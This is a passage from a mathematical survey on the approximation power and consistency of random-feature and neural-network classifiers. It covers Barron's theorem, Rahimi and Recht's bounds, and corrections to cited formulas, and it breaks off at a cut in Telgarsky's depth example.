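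Take any unit $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ and a sequence of drawn weights that approaches $(w,b)$. For $x$ in $K$ the weighted sums stay in a bounded interval, where $\sigma$ is uniformly continuous, so the drawn units approach the given unit uniformly on $K$. Every network is therefore a uniform limit on $K$ of sums of drawn units. By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, every continuous function is a limit of networks, so it is also a limit of sums of drawn units.

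The proof that the infimum over networks is $L^*$ uses a network in only one step, and a sum of drawn units can replace the network there. So for every distribution of inputs and labels, with probability 1 over the draws, the infimum of the error over plug-in classifiers built on the drawn units is also $L^*$.

### Which weight distributions work

Some condition on the weights is necessary. Suppose that there is one input in $[0,1]$, that the units are ReLUs, and that $w$ and $b$ are uniform on $[0,1]$. Each unit then equals $wx+b$ on the whole interval, so every sum of units is a straight line, which crosses $1/2$ at most once. If $\eta$ is above $1/2$ in the middle of the interval and below it at both ends, these classifiers can't reach $L^*$ with any number of units. (Bounded hidden weights can cost universality more generally, as He, Lao and colleagues (2026) note in *Phase Transition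 from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*.)

Full support is more than some activations need. Let the units be logistic, with $w$ and $b$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, and run Cybenko's argument. If a signed measure $\mu$ on $K$ integrates every drawn unit to zero, then by continuity

$$F(w,b)=\int_K \sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(x)$$

is zero for all weights in the box. The logistic function is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, and $F$ inherits this property. An analytic function that vanishes on an open set vanishes everywhere, so $\mu$ integrates every possible unit to zero, and Cybenko's lemma gives $\mu=0$. The drawn units are therefore dense. But weights of size at most 1 produce only gently sloping units, and a steep boundary built from them needs huge output weights that nearly cancel, as in the difference quotients of Leshno and colleagues.

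For the ReLU, only the direction of $(w,b)$ matters, because $\max(cz,0)=c\max(z,0)$ for $c>0$. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun, Gilbert and Tewari, 2019) accordingly proves universality for weights drawn from the unit sphere or any ellipsoid around the origin. The distribution doesn't need a density either. For example, sparse schemes set each weight to zero with some probability and otherwise draw it from a continuous distribution. *On high probability of universal approximation in random basis expansions* (Darges, 2026) extends universal approximation to such cases. The proof above also covers them, since these distributions still give every nonempty open set positive probability.

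### How many draws are enough

Fix a continuous target $f$ on $K$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Some network with $q$ units, which we call the ideal units, stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of $f$ on $K$. Let $A$ be the largest absolute value of its output weights. The hidden weights of each ideal unit have a neighbourhood in which every unit stays within $\varepsilon/(2qA)$ of the ideal one on $K$. Replacing each ideal unit with a drawn unit from its neighbourhood, while keeping the output weights, changes the output by at most $q\cdot A\cdot\varepsilon/(2qA)=\varepsilon/2$. The drawn units can therefore approximate $f$ within $\varepsilon$ if at least one of them falls in each of the $q$ neighbourhoods.

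Let $v$ be the probability of the least likely neighbourhood. All $N$ draws miss a given neighbourhood with probability at most $(1-v)^N\le e^{-vN}$, so they miss at least one of the $q$ with probability at most $qe^{-vN}$. This is at most $\delta$ when

$$N\ge \frac{1}{v}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}.$$

With five ideal units, $v=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this requires 461 draws. The number of draws grows only logarithmically with the number of units, but it can still be large because $v$ can be tiny. A ball of radius $r$ in the space of hidden weights has probability of order $r^{d+1}$, and $r$ has to shrink as $\varepsilon$ falls or as $q$ and $A$ grow.

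Darges uses the same replacement argument but prints a different number of draws:

$$N\ge\ln\left(\frac{1}{(1-(1-\delta)^{1/q})^q}-\frac{1}{1-v}\right).$$

For one ideal unit with $v=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, this asks for 3 draws, which succeed with probability 0.03. The correct number is 230. The proof requires that $(1-(1-v)^{N/q})^q\ge 1-\delta$, and solving this for $N$ gives a ratio of two logarithms,

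$$N\ge\frac{q\,\ln\big(1-(1-\delta)^{1/q}\big)}{\ln(1-v)},$$

where the paper has the logarithm of a difference. The proof also takes $v$ to be the probability of the likeliest neighbourhood, although the argument needs the least likely one, and it reverses the inequality between two lines. The qualitative theorem is unaffected. The factor $q$ in the ratio is unnecessary, and arises because Darges reserves a separate batch of draws for each ideal unit.

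Even the bound $\frac{1}{v}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$ can be very pessimistic. In the running example, suppose the ReLU units have $w$ and $b$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. A unit is a straight line on all of $[0,1]$ when $b\ge0$ and $w+b\ge0$, which has probability $3/8$. Linear combinations of two such units give any line, including $\eta(x)=x$ exactly. Ten draws contain at least two such units with probability 0.94, and twenty draws do with probability 0.999.

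Fitting the output weights keeps the required number of random units low. Suppose instead that we drew networks of five units at a time and kept the best one. The five units of a single network would land in five separate neighbourhoods, each of probability 0.01, with probability $5!\cdot 0.01^5$, or about one in 80 million. A 95% chance of success would take around 250 million networks, compared with 461 single units when the output weights are fitted.

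### "With high probability" and "almost surely"

For a target, tolerance and failure probability $\delta$ fixed in advance, the formula for $N$ gives a number of draws that is enough with probability $1-\delta$. The density theorem shows that, with probability 1, a single infinite sequence of draws works for every target and every tolerance, but the number of units needed depends on the draws and is not known in advance.

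Convergence with high probability doesn't generally imply convergence with probability 1. In the earlier example of intervals laid end to end, the chance of an error at step $k$ tended to zero, yet errors kept recurring at every point. The implication does hold for random features because their spans are nested. An extra unit can always have output weight zero, so the smallest achievable error never rises. If that error stayed above $\varepsilon$ forever with probability 0.01, it would exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 0.01 at every number of units $N$, which convergence with high probability rules out. Sun and colleagues use this argument to show that their high-probability statement is equivalent to an almost-sure theorem that Huang and colleagues proved in 2006. The equivalence concerns the best available combination of units, and the error of a combination fitted to a finite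 sample can still rise as $N$ grows.

Neufeld and Schmocker (2023), in *Universal Approximation Property of Banach Space-Valued Random Feature Models*, use another measure of success, the error averaged over the random draws. Their theorem covers any separable Banach space, a very general kind of space with a notion of distance. If the features can approximate every element of the space when we choose their parameters freely, and the random parameters have full support, then random features can also approximate every element, with an average error as small as desired. The proof uses the law of large numbers.

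For networks, the theorem allows any continuous non-polynomial activation with limited growth, and it covers unbounded inputs and the approximation of derivatives. Classification uses the space $L^1(P_X)$, where the distance between two functions is their average gap. If the inputs have enough finite moments, random networks can approximate $\eta$ so that the average gap, averaged again over the draws, is below $\varepsilon$. The expected excess risk is then below $2\varepsilon$ by the plug-in inequality.

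### A rate for one class of targets

In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht bound the error directly in terms of $N$ for a restricted set of targets. Let $\phi(x;w)$ be a unit with parameters $w$ and values between $-1$ and 1, and let $p(w)$ be the density from which the method draws the parameters. The class $\mathcal{F}_p$ consists of the functions

$$f(x)=\int \alpha(w)\,\phi(x;w)\,dw\quad\text{with } |\alpha(w)|\le C\,p(w).$$

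A function in this class can give each unit a weight at most proportional to the probability density of drawing that unit. For sinusoidal units, this means the magnitude of the Fourier transform of $f$ at frequency $w$ is at most $C\,p(w)$. If the frequencies are drawn from a Gaussian, only very smooth functions belong to the class.

For any $f$ in the class and any distribution of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$ there are output weights for which the root-mean-square gap from $f$ is at most

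$$\frac{C}{\sqrt N}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta}\right).$$

The proof assigns unit $k$ the output weight $\alpha(w_k)/(N\,p(w_k))$. The network is then an average of $N$ independent random functions, each of size at most $C$ and each equal to $f$ in expectation, so it is typically within $C/\sqrt N$ of $f$. Replacing one draw changes the average by at most $2C/N$, so large deviations are rare, which accounts for the logarithm. Earlier proofs of the same rate also used randomly sampled units, but drew them from a distribution that depends on $f$. In Rahimi and Recht's construction, only the output weights depend on $f$.

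The running example has a representation of this kind. Let $\phi(x;t)$ be 1 when $x\ge t$ and 0 otherwise, with $t$ uniform on $[0,1]$. Then $\int_0^1\phi(x;t)\,dt=x$, so $\eta$ is in the class with $C=1$. The network from the proof outputs the fraction of drawn thresholds that are at or below $x$. With $N=100$, the root-mean-square gap between this output and $\eta$ is typically about 0.04, well below the bound of 0.34 for $\delta=0.05$. The plug-in classifier switches labels at the middle threshold, and its average excess risk is about 0.0025. Putting all the output weight on the threshold nearest $1/2$ instead lowers the average excess risk to about 0.00005.

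Rahimi and Recht also bound the risk of the fitted classifier. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the score, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the risk exceeds the lowest in $\mathcal{F}_p$ by at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)LC\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

The hinge loss satisfies the condition with $L=1$, but the 0-1 loss does not, since it jumps when a score changes sign. To reach the Bayes error we therefore need Zhang's inequality, which bounds the excess classification risk by the excess hinge risk. The excess hinge risk also includes the gap between the best hinge risk in $\mathcal{F}_p$ and the best over all measurable functions. For a fixed $C$ this gap is usually positive, because continuous units make every function in the class continuous, while the ideal hinge score jumps between $-1$ and $1$. The gap closes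 only if $C$ grows, and $C$ must grow more slowly than both $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt N$.

At ordinary sizes the bound is weak. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 units, $C=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the explicit constants in the proof give a bound of about 2.2 on the excess hinge risk, although a classifier that scores every input zero has a hinge risk of only 1. The constant $C$ may also be very large. Under Gaussian inputs, approximating even a single ReLU neuron can require exponentially many random features or exponentially large output weights as $d$ grows, as He and colleagues report.

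Rahimi and Recht write that experiments are the most reliable way to check whether $\mathcal{F}_p$ is rich enough. They compared random thresholds on single inputs with AdaBoost, which chooses such thresholds one at a time, on three tasks: predicting from census-style records, recognizing human activity and detecting network intrusions. Random thresholds needed more units to reach the same accuracy, but they reached it between ten and a thousand times faster. The same sampling distribution worked for all three datasets once the inputs had mean zero and unit variance. These results are good evidence that random features can be a faster substitute for AdaBoost, but they don't show how close the classifiers came to the Bayes error, which nobody knew for these datasets.

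### From the restricted class to every distribution

A rate for a restricted class leads to a guarantee for every distribution if the class is dense in the continuous functions. Sun and colleagues prove density for a slightly larger class, in which the ratio $\alpha(w)/p(w)$ only needs a finite mean square under the sampling distribution. This class is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the type of function space used in kernel methods. It is dense if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial and grows no faster than some power, and the sampling distribution has full support and enough finite moments.

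Density follows from the countable-balls argument without the kernel. The kernel adds control of the output weights, which makes learning from data possible. Sun and colleagues analyse a method that draws ReLU weights uniformly from the unit sphere and fits output weights whose squares sum to at most $R^2$. They show that the method is universally consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible for every distribution as the data grow. The number of features and $R$ must grow too. The required $R$ depends on how large a function in the class must be to approximate the target. The learner doesn't know this size, and the result gives no convergence rate. In their experiments, random ReLU features were about as accurate as random sinusoids and generally took less computation. On targets built by composing functions, trained three-layer networks beat both the random features and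 trained two-layer networks.

Neufeld and Schmocker similarly relax Rahimi and Recht's condition, replacing the maximum of the ratio with an average, and extend the rate to other measures of error. In $L^p$ the error falls as $N^{-1/2}$ for $p\ge2$, if the average for the target is finite at the required order. For $p$ between 1 and 2 it falls as $N^{-(1-1/p)}$, which is $N^{-1/3}$ at $p=1.5$, and at $p=1$ there is no rate. The average gap under $P_X$ is never larger than the root-mean-square gap, so the $N^{-1/2}$ rate still holds for classification when the target also meets the condition for $p=2$. They also note that, for least squares, on the order of $\sqrt n\ln n$ features can be enough for $n$ examples.

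### Keeping the best of many projections

Picking the one threshold nearest $1/2$ in the running example is a simple case of the other design. Boutin and Coupkova (2021) study this design in *Optimality and complexity of classification by random projection*. Their method first replaces $x$ by the list of all $D=\binom{d+k}{k}$ products of its $d$ coordinates up to degree $k$, including the constant 1. It then draws a random direction, projects every example onto it, and chooses the threshold that makes the fewest training errors. After $N$ draws it keeps the best classifier. For $k=1$ the decision boundary is a hyperplane, and for larger $k$ it is the zero set of a polynomial.

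Suppose first that the Bayes classifier is linear. Their Theorem 3 states that, with $k=1$, the excess risk then tends to zero in probability as $N$ grows. Each random direction has some probability $p>0$ of being close to the ideal one, so the probability that none of the $N$ draws is close is $(1-p)^N$. A hyperplane with nearly the right direction disagrees with the Bayes classifier only in a thin wedge. If the two class densities, weighted by class probability, never exceed $M$, the excess risk is at most $M$ times the volume of the wedge.

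For other Bayes classifiers the argument resembles Cybenko's, with polynomials in place of networks:

1. By Lusin's theorem, a continuous function $g$ equals the Bayes rule, with labels $-1$ and 1, outside a set of volume $\tau$.
2. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial of some degree $k$ stays close to $g$ on the bounded region that contains the inputs.
3. With enough draws, the coefficients of some random polynomial are close to those of the ideal one, up to scale, so the two polynomials have the same sign wherever the ideal one is not near zero.

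Their Theorem 4 combines the last two steps, and Theorem 5 adds the first. Corollary 4 concludes that the excess risk tends to zero in probability as $k$ and $N$ go to infinity. $k$ must be chosen before $N$, because the tolerance determines $k$, and $k$ determines how large $N$ must be. If $k$ grows while $N$ stays fixed, the draws spread over more and more coefficients and may not come near any useful polynomial.

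Theorem 4 needs a correction. It states that a random polynomial can come within $\varepsilon$ of any continuous function, but the polynomial's coefficient vector has length 1. At $x=0$ the polynomial equals its constant term, which is at most 1 in size, so it cannot come close to the constant function 10. The proof shows instead that a positive multiple of a random polynomial is close to the target. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change signs, so the results on classification still hold.

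Corollary 4 also assumes bounded densities, because it bounds the excess risk by $M\tau$. Applying Lusin's theorem to $P_X$ instead of volume removes this assumption, as it did for Cybenko's Theorem 3.

In the linear case, choosing the threshold removes the need for densities as well. Let the Bayes classifier predict 1 where $w\cdot x\ge t$, with $w$ of length 1 and inputs of length at most $R$. The strip where $t-s\le w\cdot x<t$ shrinks to nothing as $s$ falls to zero, so its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ for some $s>0$. If a drawn direction $a$ is within $s/(2R)$ of $w$, then $a\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ differ by at most $s/2$. The rule $a\cdot x\ge t-s/2$ therefore agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere outside the strip, and the best threshold for $a$ gives an error at least as low.

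### The number of projections

Boutin and Coupkova also calculate how many draws are enough. In their formula, the drawn coefficient vector must lie within $1/(4D)$ of the ideal one, which they take to have length 1, on inputs from a region of diameter 1. The fraction of the sphere that close to a given point falls roughly like $(1/(4D))^{D-1}$. Their table of required draws, for $k=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, doesn't match the formula:

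| Inputs $d$ | Draws in their table | Draws from their formula | With the angle corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 165 | 662 |
| 3 | 117 | 2,784 | about 22,200 |
| 4 | 592 | 61,581 | about 983,000 |
| 5 | 3,278 | 1.69 million | 54 million |
| 10 | 47,292,177 | $2.5\times10^{14}$ | $2.5\times10^{17}$ |

The printed numbers come from substituting an angle for the square of its sine in the formula. The formula also doubles the correct angle. Two points on the unit sphere at distance $c$ are separated by an angle of $2\arcsin(c/2)$, but the formula uses $4\arcsin(c/2)$, which makes the target region too large.

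The errors do little harm to the claim that the table supports, which concerns overfitting. Projecting $n$ examples onto a line puts them in order, and a threshold can then split them in at most $2n$ ways, so $N$ projections produce at most $2nN$ labellings. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training error and the true error of every candidate differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{16Nn}{\delta}}.$$

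Neither $d$ nor $k$ appears, and $N$ appears only inside a logarithm. For 10 inputs and 10,000 examples, the table gives 0.160, compared with 0.279 for a classifier that optimises over all hyperplanes. Correcting the number of draws raises 0.160 to 0.209, still below 0.279. But nobody can make $10^{17}$ draws, so the calculation doesn't describe a practical way to reach the optimum.

When the data are fixed, extra draws can also make the classifier worse. Theorem 6 of Boutin and Coupkova shows that, for any training set of distinct inputs, there is a degree $k$ for which the training error goes to zero as $N$ grows. In the running example, a classifier with zero training error reproduces the quarter of the labels that contradict the Bayes classifier. The bound on the gap doesn't rule this out, because it exceeds 1 when $N$ is large enough. With 200 examples and $\delta=0.1$, this happens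 beyond about two million draws.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

Boutin and Coupkova tested the method on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each with 8 by 8 pixels. For two tasks they used 20,000 projections and 200 training images. To tell zeros from ones, they used 2,000 projections and 100 training images. They averaged the errors over ten random splits:

| Task | Error on | Random projections | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine |
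|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | training images | 0.163 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| | test images | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| At most 4, or larger | training images | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| | test images | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Zero or one | training images | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | test images | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They emphasise that random projections had the smallest gap between training and test error on the two harder tasks, and recommend the method where data are scarce and robustness matters. On the even-or-odd task, however, logistic regression has a larger gap but makes about half as many errors, with an error rate of 0.11 against 0.21 for random projections. The Bayes error therefore can't be much above 0.11, so roughly half or more of the 0.21 is excess risk. On the task of separating small digits from large ones, all three methods do no better than guessing, so a smaller gap is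 no advantage.

The formula for the number of draws gives roughly $10^{156}$ projections of 64 pixels. This is very conservative, since 2,000 are enough to separate zeros from ones with 2% error. So few are enough because many different boundaries can separate two such distinct classes. Far fewer boundaries work for even and odd digits. Among 20,000 random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest to any given direction is typically still about 60 degrees away. Logistic regression can instead turn its boundary to fit the data.

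## How many units the theorems leave unstated

As units are added, the error of the best network approaches the Bayes error, but density alone doesn't determine how many units a given accuracy requires. That number depends on the input dimension, the shape of the target, and whether the hidden weights can adapt to it. For some problems with ten inputs, the known constructions use billions of units. For other problems, it takes exponentially many random units to match a few trained ones.

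### Cells and derivatives

The staircase network for one input extends to $d$ inputs. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a version that divides the unit cube into cells of side $\delta$, small enough that the target hardly changes within a cell, and builds a ReLU network with two hidden layers that is roughly constant on each cell. The network has on the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ units. With $\delta=0.1$, this is about 100 units for two inputs and $10^{10}$ for ten. This exponential growth in $d$ is known as the curse of dimensionality.

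Smooth targets need fewer units. If the derivatives of order $s$ are bounded in mean square, polynomials and splines with $N$ terms reach a root-mean-square error of order $N^{-s/d}$, as Barron (1993) notes in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Mhaskar with a 1996 proof that one-hidden-layer networks achieve the best possible order for such targets. ("Best possible" assumes that the weights depend continuously on the target.) At this rate, cutting the error tenfold multiplies $N$ by $10^{d/s}$:

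| Inputs $d$ | One derivative | Two derivatives | Ten derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | $10^{50}$ | $10^{10}$ |

For a target function with ten inputs and two derivatives, halving the error takes 32 times as many units. If the target is $\eta$, the plug-in inequality's bound on the excess risk falls at the same rate.

### Barron's theorem

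Barron found a large class of targets for which the exponent does not get worse as $d$ grows. Write $f$ as a combination of waves, $f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega$, and let

$$C_f=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

This constant is large when $f$ gives much weight to rapid oscillations.

> **Theorem** (Barron). Let $C_f$ be finite and $\sigma$ sigmoidal. For every probability distribution $\mu$ on the ball of radius $r$ and every $N$, some network $f_N$ with $N$ hidden units and an added constant satisfies
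> $$\int (f-f_N)^2\,d\mu\le\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{N}.$$

For sigmoids with values between 0 and 1, Barron removes the factor 2 in a note added in proof. If $\eta$ is in the class and $\mu=P_X$, the plug-in inequality bounds the excess risk by $2rC_\eta/\sqrt N$. With $rC_\eta=1$, this bound is 0.02 at 10,000 units, regardless of the number of inputs.

The proof draws the units at random from a distribution that depends on $f$, in three steps:

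1. Apart from the constant $f(0)$, $f$ is an average of waves, each varying in a single direction and at most $rC_f$ in size. The average gives frequency $\omega$ a weight proportional to $|\omega||\hat f(\omega)|$.
2. Along its direction, each wave is close to a staircase whose steps have total height at most $2rC_f$, and a steep sigmoid is close to a step. So $f-f(0)$ is a limit of averages of sigmoidal units, each at most $2rC_f$ in size.
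3. Draw $N$ units independently from such an average and take their mean. Its expected squared error is the variance of one draw divided by $N$, which is at most $(2rC_f)^2/N$. At least one set of draws does no worse than the expectation.

A faster rate is possible when there are few inputs. In the running example, $\eta(x)=x$ on an interval of radius $1/2$, so the improved bound on the squared error is $1/(4N)$, but a staircase of $N$ equal steps achieves order $1/N^2$. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz later improved Barron's root-mean-square rate from $N^{-1/2}$ to $N^{-1/2-1/(2d)}$, which is $N^{-1}$ for one input and $N^{-0.55}$ for ten.

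The error bound can also depend on the dimension through $C_f$. Barron points out that $C_f$ is often exponentially large in $d$, and that this is typical for functions that depend only on the distance from a centre. The Gaussian bump $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ is an exception, with $C_f\le\sqrt d$, so on the unit ball in 100 dimensions, 10,000 sigmoidal units can approximate it with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. Ordinary smoothness guarantees a finite $C_f$ only when $f$ has slightly more than $d/2$ derivatives, and with $s=d/2$ derivatives the classical rate $N^{-s/d}$ is already $N^{-1/2}$. Part of the improvement over the classical rate therefore comes from excluding rough functions. The class also excludes any $\eta$ that jumps, because every function with finite $C_f$ is continuously differentiable.

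### Units chosen before the target

The rest of the gain comes from fitting the hidden weights to the target. Barron also proved that, for any $N$ functions fixed in advance, some target with $C_f\le C$ on the unit cube differs from every weighted sum of them by a root-mean-square error of at least

$$\kappa\,\frac{C}{d}\,N^{-1/d},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $d$. The squared error therefore can't fall faster than $N^{-2/d}$ over the whole class. For ten inputs, cutting it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many fixed functions, compared with ten times as many adjustable units under the upper bound. The advantage appears from three inputs upwards.

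The proof uses many mutually orthogonal waves of similar frequency, where orthogonal means that the average of the product of any two is zero. The weighted sums of the $N$ fixed functions form a space of at most $N$ dimensions. If $2N$ orthogonal functions of size 1 are projected onto this space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most $N$, so on average at least half of a function's squared size lies outside the space. The cosines $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$, with whole-number vectors $k$, serve as the orthogonal functions. In high dimensions, $2N$ of them fit within a modest range of frequencies, so each belongs to the class after mild rescaling.

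Random features are fixed once drawn, so this bound applies to every draw. The unexplained share, averaged over the cosines, is at least half for every draw, so it is also at least half when averaged over the draws. Therefore, whatever distribution produced the features, some single cosine has an unexplained share of at least half on average over the draws.

This does not conflict with Rahimi and Recht's $1/\sqrt N$ bound, because their class is smaller. A target in their class may give each unit at most $C$ times the weight that the sampling density gives it. With 20 inputs, there are 184,756 cosines whose $k$ has ten ones and ten zeros. All have the same frequency $|\omega|=2\pi\sqrt{10}\approx 20$, so Barron's constant is about 20 for each. If the features are drawn uniformly from these cosines, a target equal to one of them gives weight 1 to a feature of probability $1/184{,}756$, so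 its $C$ is 184,756. Rahimi and Recht's bound then drops below 1 only after about 34 billion draws, although a single trained cosine unit reproduces the target exactly.

### Random features and a single ReLU unit

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove results about both what random features can approximate and what they cannot. Their upper bound on the error is again of order $C/\sqrt N$ for targets that are averages of random units with weights of at most $C$. They also show that polynomials are such averages, but for degree $k$ in $d$ variables their bound on $C$ includes the factor $(12d)^{2k^2}$. For quadratics in ten variables this factor is about $4\times10^{16}$.

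Their lower bound concerns the target $\max(w^*\cdot x+b^*,0)$, a single ReLU unit, with standard Gaussian inputs. To see the idea in a simpler linear case, suppose the target is $w^*\cdot x$ with $|w^*|=1$, and the features are $w_i\cdot x$ for random directions $w_i$. The features can reproduce only the part of $w^*$ that lies in their span, and with at most $d/2$ of them, much of $w^*$ typically lies outside it. Yehudai and Shamir prove that the squared error is then at least $1/4$ with probability close to 1, whereas one linear unit is enough if its weights are learned.

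For the ReLU target the cost is exponential. Suppose $|w^*|=d^3$ and the features are functions of random projections of the input, which includes the units of a deep network with random weights. There is a bias $b^*$ of size at most $6d^4+1$ for which, with high probability, a squared error of $1/50$ or less requires

$$N\cdot\max_k|a_k|\ge\frac{e^{c\,d}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c>0$, where the $a_k$ are the output weights. The proof adds up about $6d^2$ ReLU units into a zigzag that oscillates rapidly along the direction $w^*$. Any function fixed in advance is almost uncorrelated with this zigzag for nearly all directions. If random features could approximate every ReLU unit cheaply, they could approximate the zigzag too, which is impossible.

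Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, removed it by proving that the number of features must be exponential in $d$ whatever the output weights. They also prove a simpler bound for parities, which are products of subsets of $n$ inputs, each equal to $\pm1$. The $2^n$ parities are orthogonal, so Barron's projection argument applies. For $n=30$, a mean squared error of 0.1 on every parity requires at least 966 million features. A one-hidden-layer network needs at most 31 ReLU units for any one parity, because a parity depends only on how many of the chosen inputs are $-1$.

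How much the ReLU result shows depends on the accuracy it demands. The target's output varies on a scale of $d^3$, so a squared error of $1/50$ is a relative error of about $1/(7d^3)$, or 0.014% for ten inputs. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, treat accuracy and dimension together. For targets on $[-1,1]^d$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ under the uniform distribution, they show that the number of random ReLU units is

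$$\exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\min\left\{\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\!\Big(\frac{d\varepsilon^2}{L^2}+2\Big),\;d\ln\!\Big(\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2d}+2\Big)\right\}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The lower bound allows output weights of any size. If $L/\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the number of units grows only as a power of $d$. It becomes exponential in $d$ when the accuracy must improve with the dimension, as it does in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem. The mild case is partly a matter of scale, though: on this cube, the best constant already approximates every such target with a root-mean-square error of at most $0.64L$.

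These lower bounds are for squared error, and classification can require far fewer features. The region where a ReLU unit exceeds a positive threshold is a half-space. With probability 1, $d$ random linear features and a constant can represent every half-space exactly, so they can represent this decision rule even though they approximate the ReLU unit itself poorly. For classification error, Kamath and colleagues prove only a much weaker bound, about $n$ features for the family of $n$ rules that each copy one input. They explain that stronger bounds are hard to obtain because one that grew faster than every power of the problem size, for an explicit family of rules, would settle a major open problem about circuits made of threshold gates.

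*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) gives a contrasting result for classification. Suppose stochastic gradient descent with slightly rounded gradients can learn every rule in some family under every input distribution. Then there is a distribution of random features, suited to the family but not to the individual rule, such that a moderate number of them approximates at least 99% of the rules. This number is at most a power of the training steps times the parameters, divided by the gradient precision. Trained hidden weights can therefore have an exponential advantage on typical rules only where gradient descent relies on favourable input distributions. Karchmer and Malach regard this as a limitation of gradient descent, since random features are known to be weak.

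### The cost of a decision boundary

To match the Bayes classifier, a network only has to approximate the boundary where $\eta$ crosses $1/2$. Suppose the inputs lie in the unit cube and the Bayes classifier predicts 1 when the last coordinate $x_d$ is at least $b(x')$, where $x'$ is the other $d-1$ coordinates. Let $\hat b$ be a one-hidden-layer network that approximates $b$. Then $1/2+x_d-\hat b(x')$ is also a one-hidden-layer network, with at most two extra ReLU units. Its plug-in classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier only between the surfaces $x_d=b(x')$ and $x_d=\hat b(x')$. If the input density is at most $M$, the two classifiers disagree with probability at most $M$ times the average gap between these surfaces.

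The exact values of $\eta$ away from the decision boundary do not matter for classification. Above the boundary, $\eta$ could alternate between 0.6 and 0.9 on a checkerboard of $10^{10}$ cells. A classifier can ignore this pattern because both values exceed 1/2, whereas a network that estimates $\eta$ would have to reproduce it.

The earlier rates now apply to $b$, which has one input fewer. With $s$ derivatives, the average gap is of order $N^{-s/(d-1)}$. If $b$ is in Barron's class, the gap is at most $rC_b/\sqrt N$, where $r$ is the radius of a ball containing the points $x'$. The excess risk is smaller still if $\eta$ passes through $1/2$ with slope at most $S$ in the direction of $x_d$. The weight $|2\eta-1|$ is then at most $2S$ times the distance from the boundary, and integrating over the gap gives

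$$L(g)-L^*\le SM\,\frac{r^2C_b^2}{N}.$$

This is the general form of the squared excess risk $(t-1/2)^2$ for a misplaced threshold in the running example.

Most boundaries are not the graph of one function. Petersen and Voigtlaender proved in 2018 that deep ReLU networks can also handle boundaries made of several smooth pieces. With $d$ inputs and pieces that have $s$ derivatives, on the order of $v^{-(d-1)/s}$ nonzero weights are enough to misclassify a volume of at most $v$, and no smaller order is possible if the weights have limited precision. For ten inputs, two derivatives and $v=0.01$, this is $10^9$ before constants. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender later showed that if the boundary is locally of Barron's type, the exponent does not depend on the dimension, which enters only through a polynomial factor.

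### Most labelings are out of reach

Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, use a counting argument to show that, without any regularity in the boundary, a small network fails on almost every problem. If each of $m$ fixed input points is labeled by a fair coin flip, a given classifier disagrees with the labels on about half the points, and the probability that it disagrees on less than a fraction $1/2-t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. If a family of classifiers can produce at most $\Pi(m)$ different labelings of the points, the probability that any member disagrees on less than that fraction is at most $\Pi(m)\,e^{-2mt^2}$.

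A ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, counting the output layer, can produce at most $\Pi(m) \le (4eLm)^{LW}$ labelings of $m$ points. With one hidden layer, 10 inputs and 100 units, it has 1,201 weights and can produce at most about $e^{46{,}100}$ labelings of ten million points. Any one of these agrees with at most a fraction $e^{-2mt^2}$ of all possible labelings on more than $1/2+t$ of the points, and for $t=0.05$ that fraction is $e^{-50{,}000}$. So for all but a fraction $e^{-3{,}800}$ of the possible labelings, every such network mislabels at least 45% of the points. Each labeling defines a problem whose Bayes error is zero, and a network with ten million units could label every point correctly.

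Kůrková and Sanguineti also give each point its own label probability, since labels in real tasks are not coin flips. The smallest error in the family of classifiers then concentrates near the lowest expected error of any single member. If that expected error is small, one classifier does well on almost every labeling likely to occur. A small network can therefore succeed only because the tasks people care about are a very unusual sample of all labelings.

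### What depth saves

Some rules are cheap for deep networks and exponentially expensive for shallow ones. Mukherjee and Talukdar present a construction of Telgarsky's that repeats the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on $[0,1/2]$ and falls back to 0 on $[1/2,1]$. Two ReLU units produce it on $[0,1]$:

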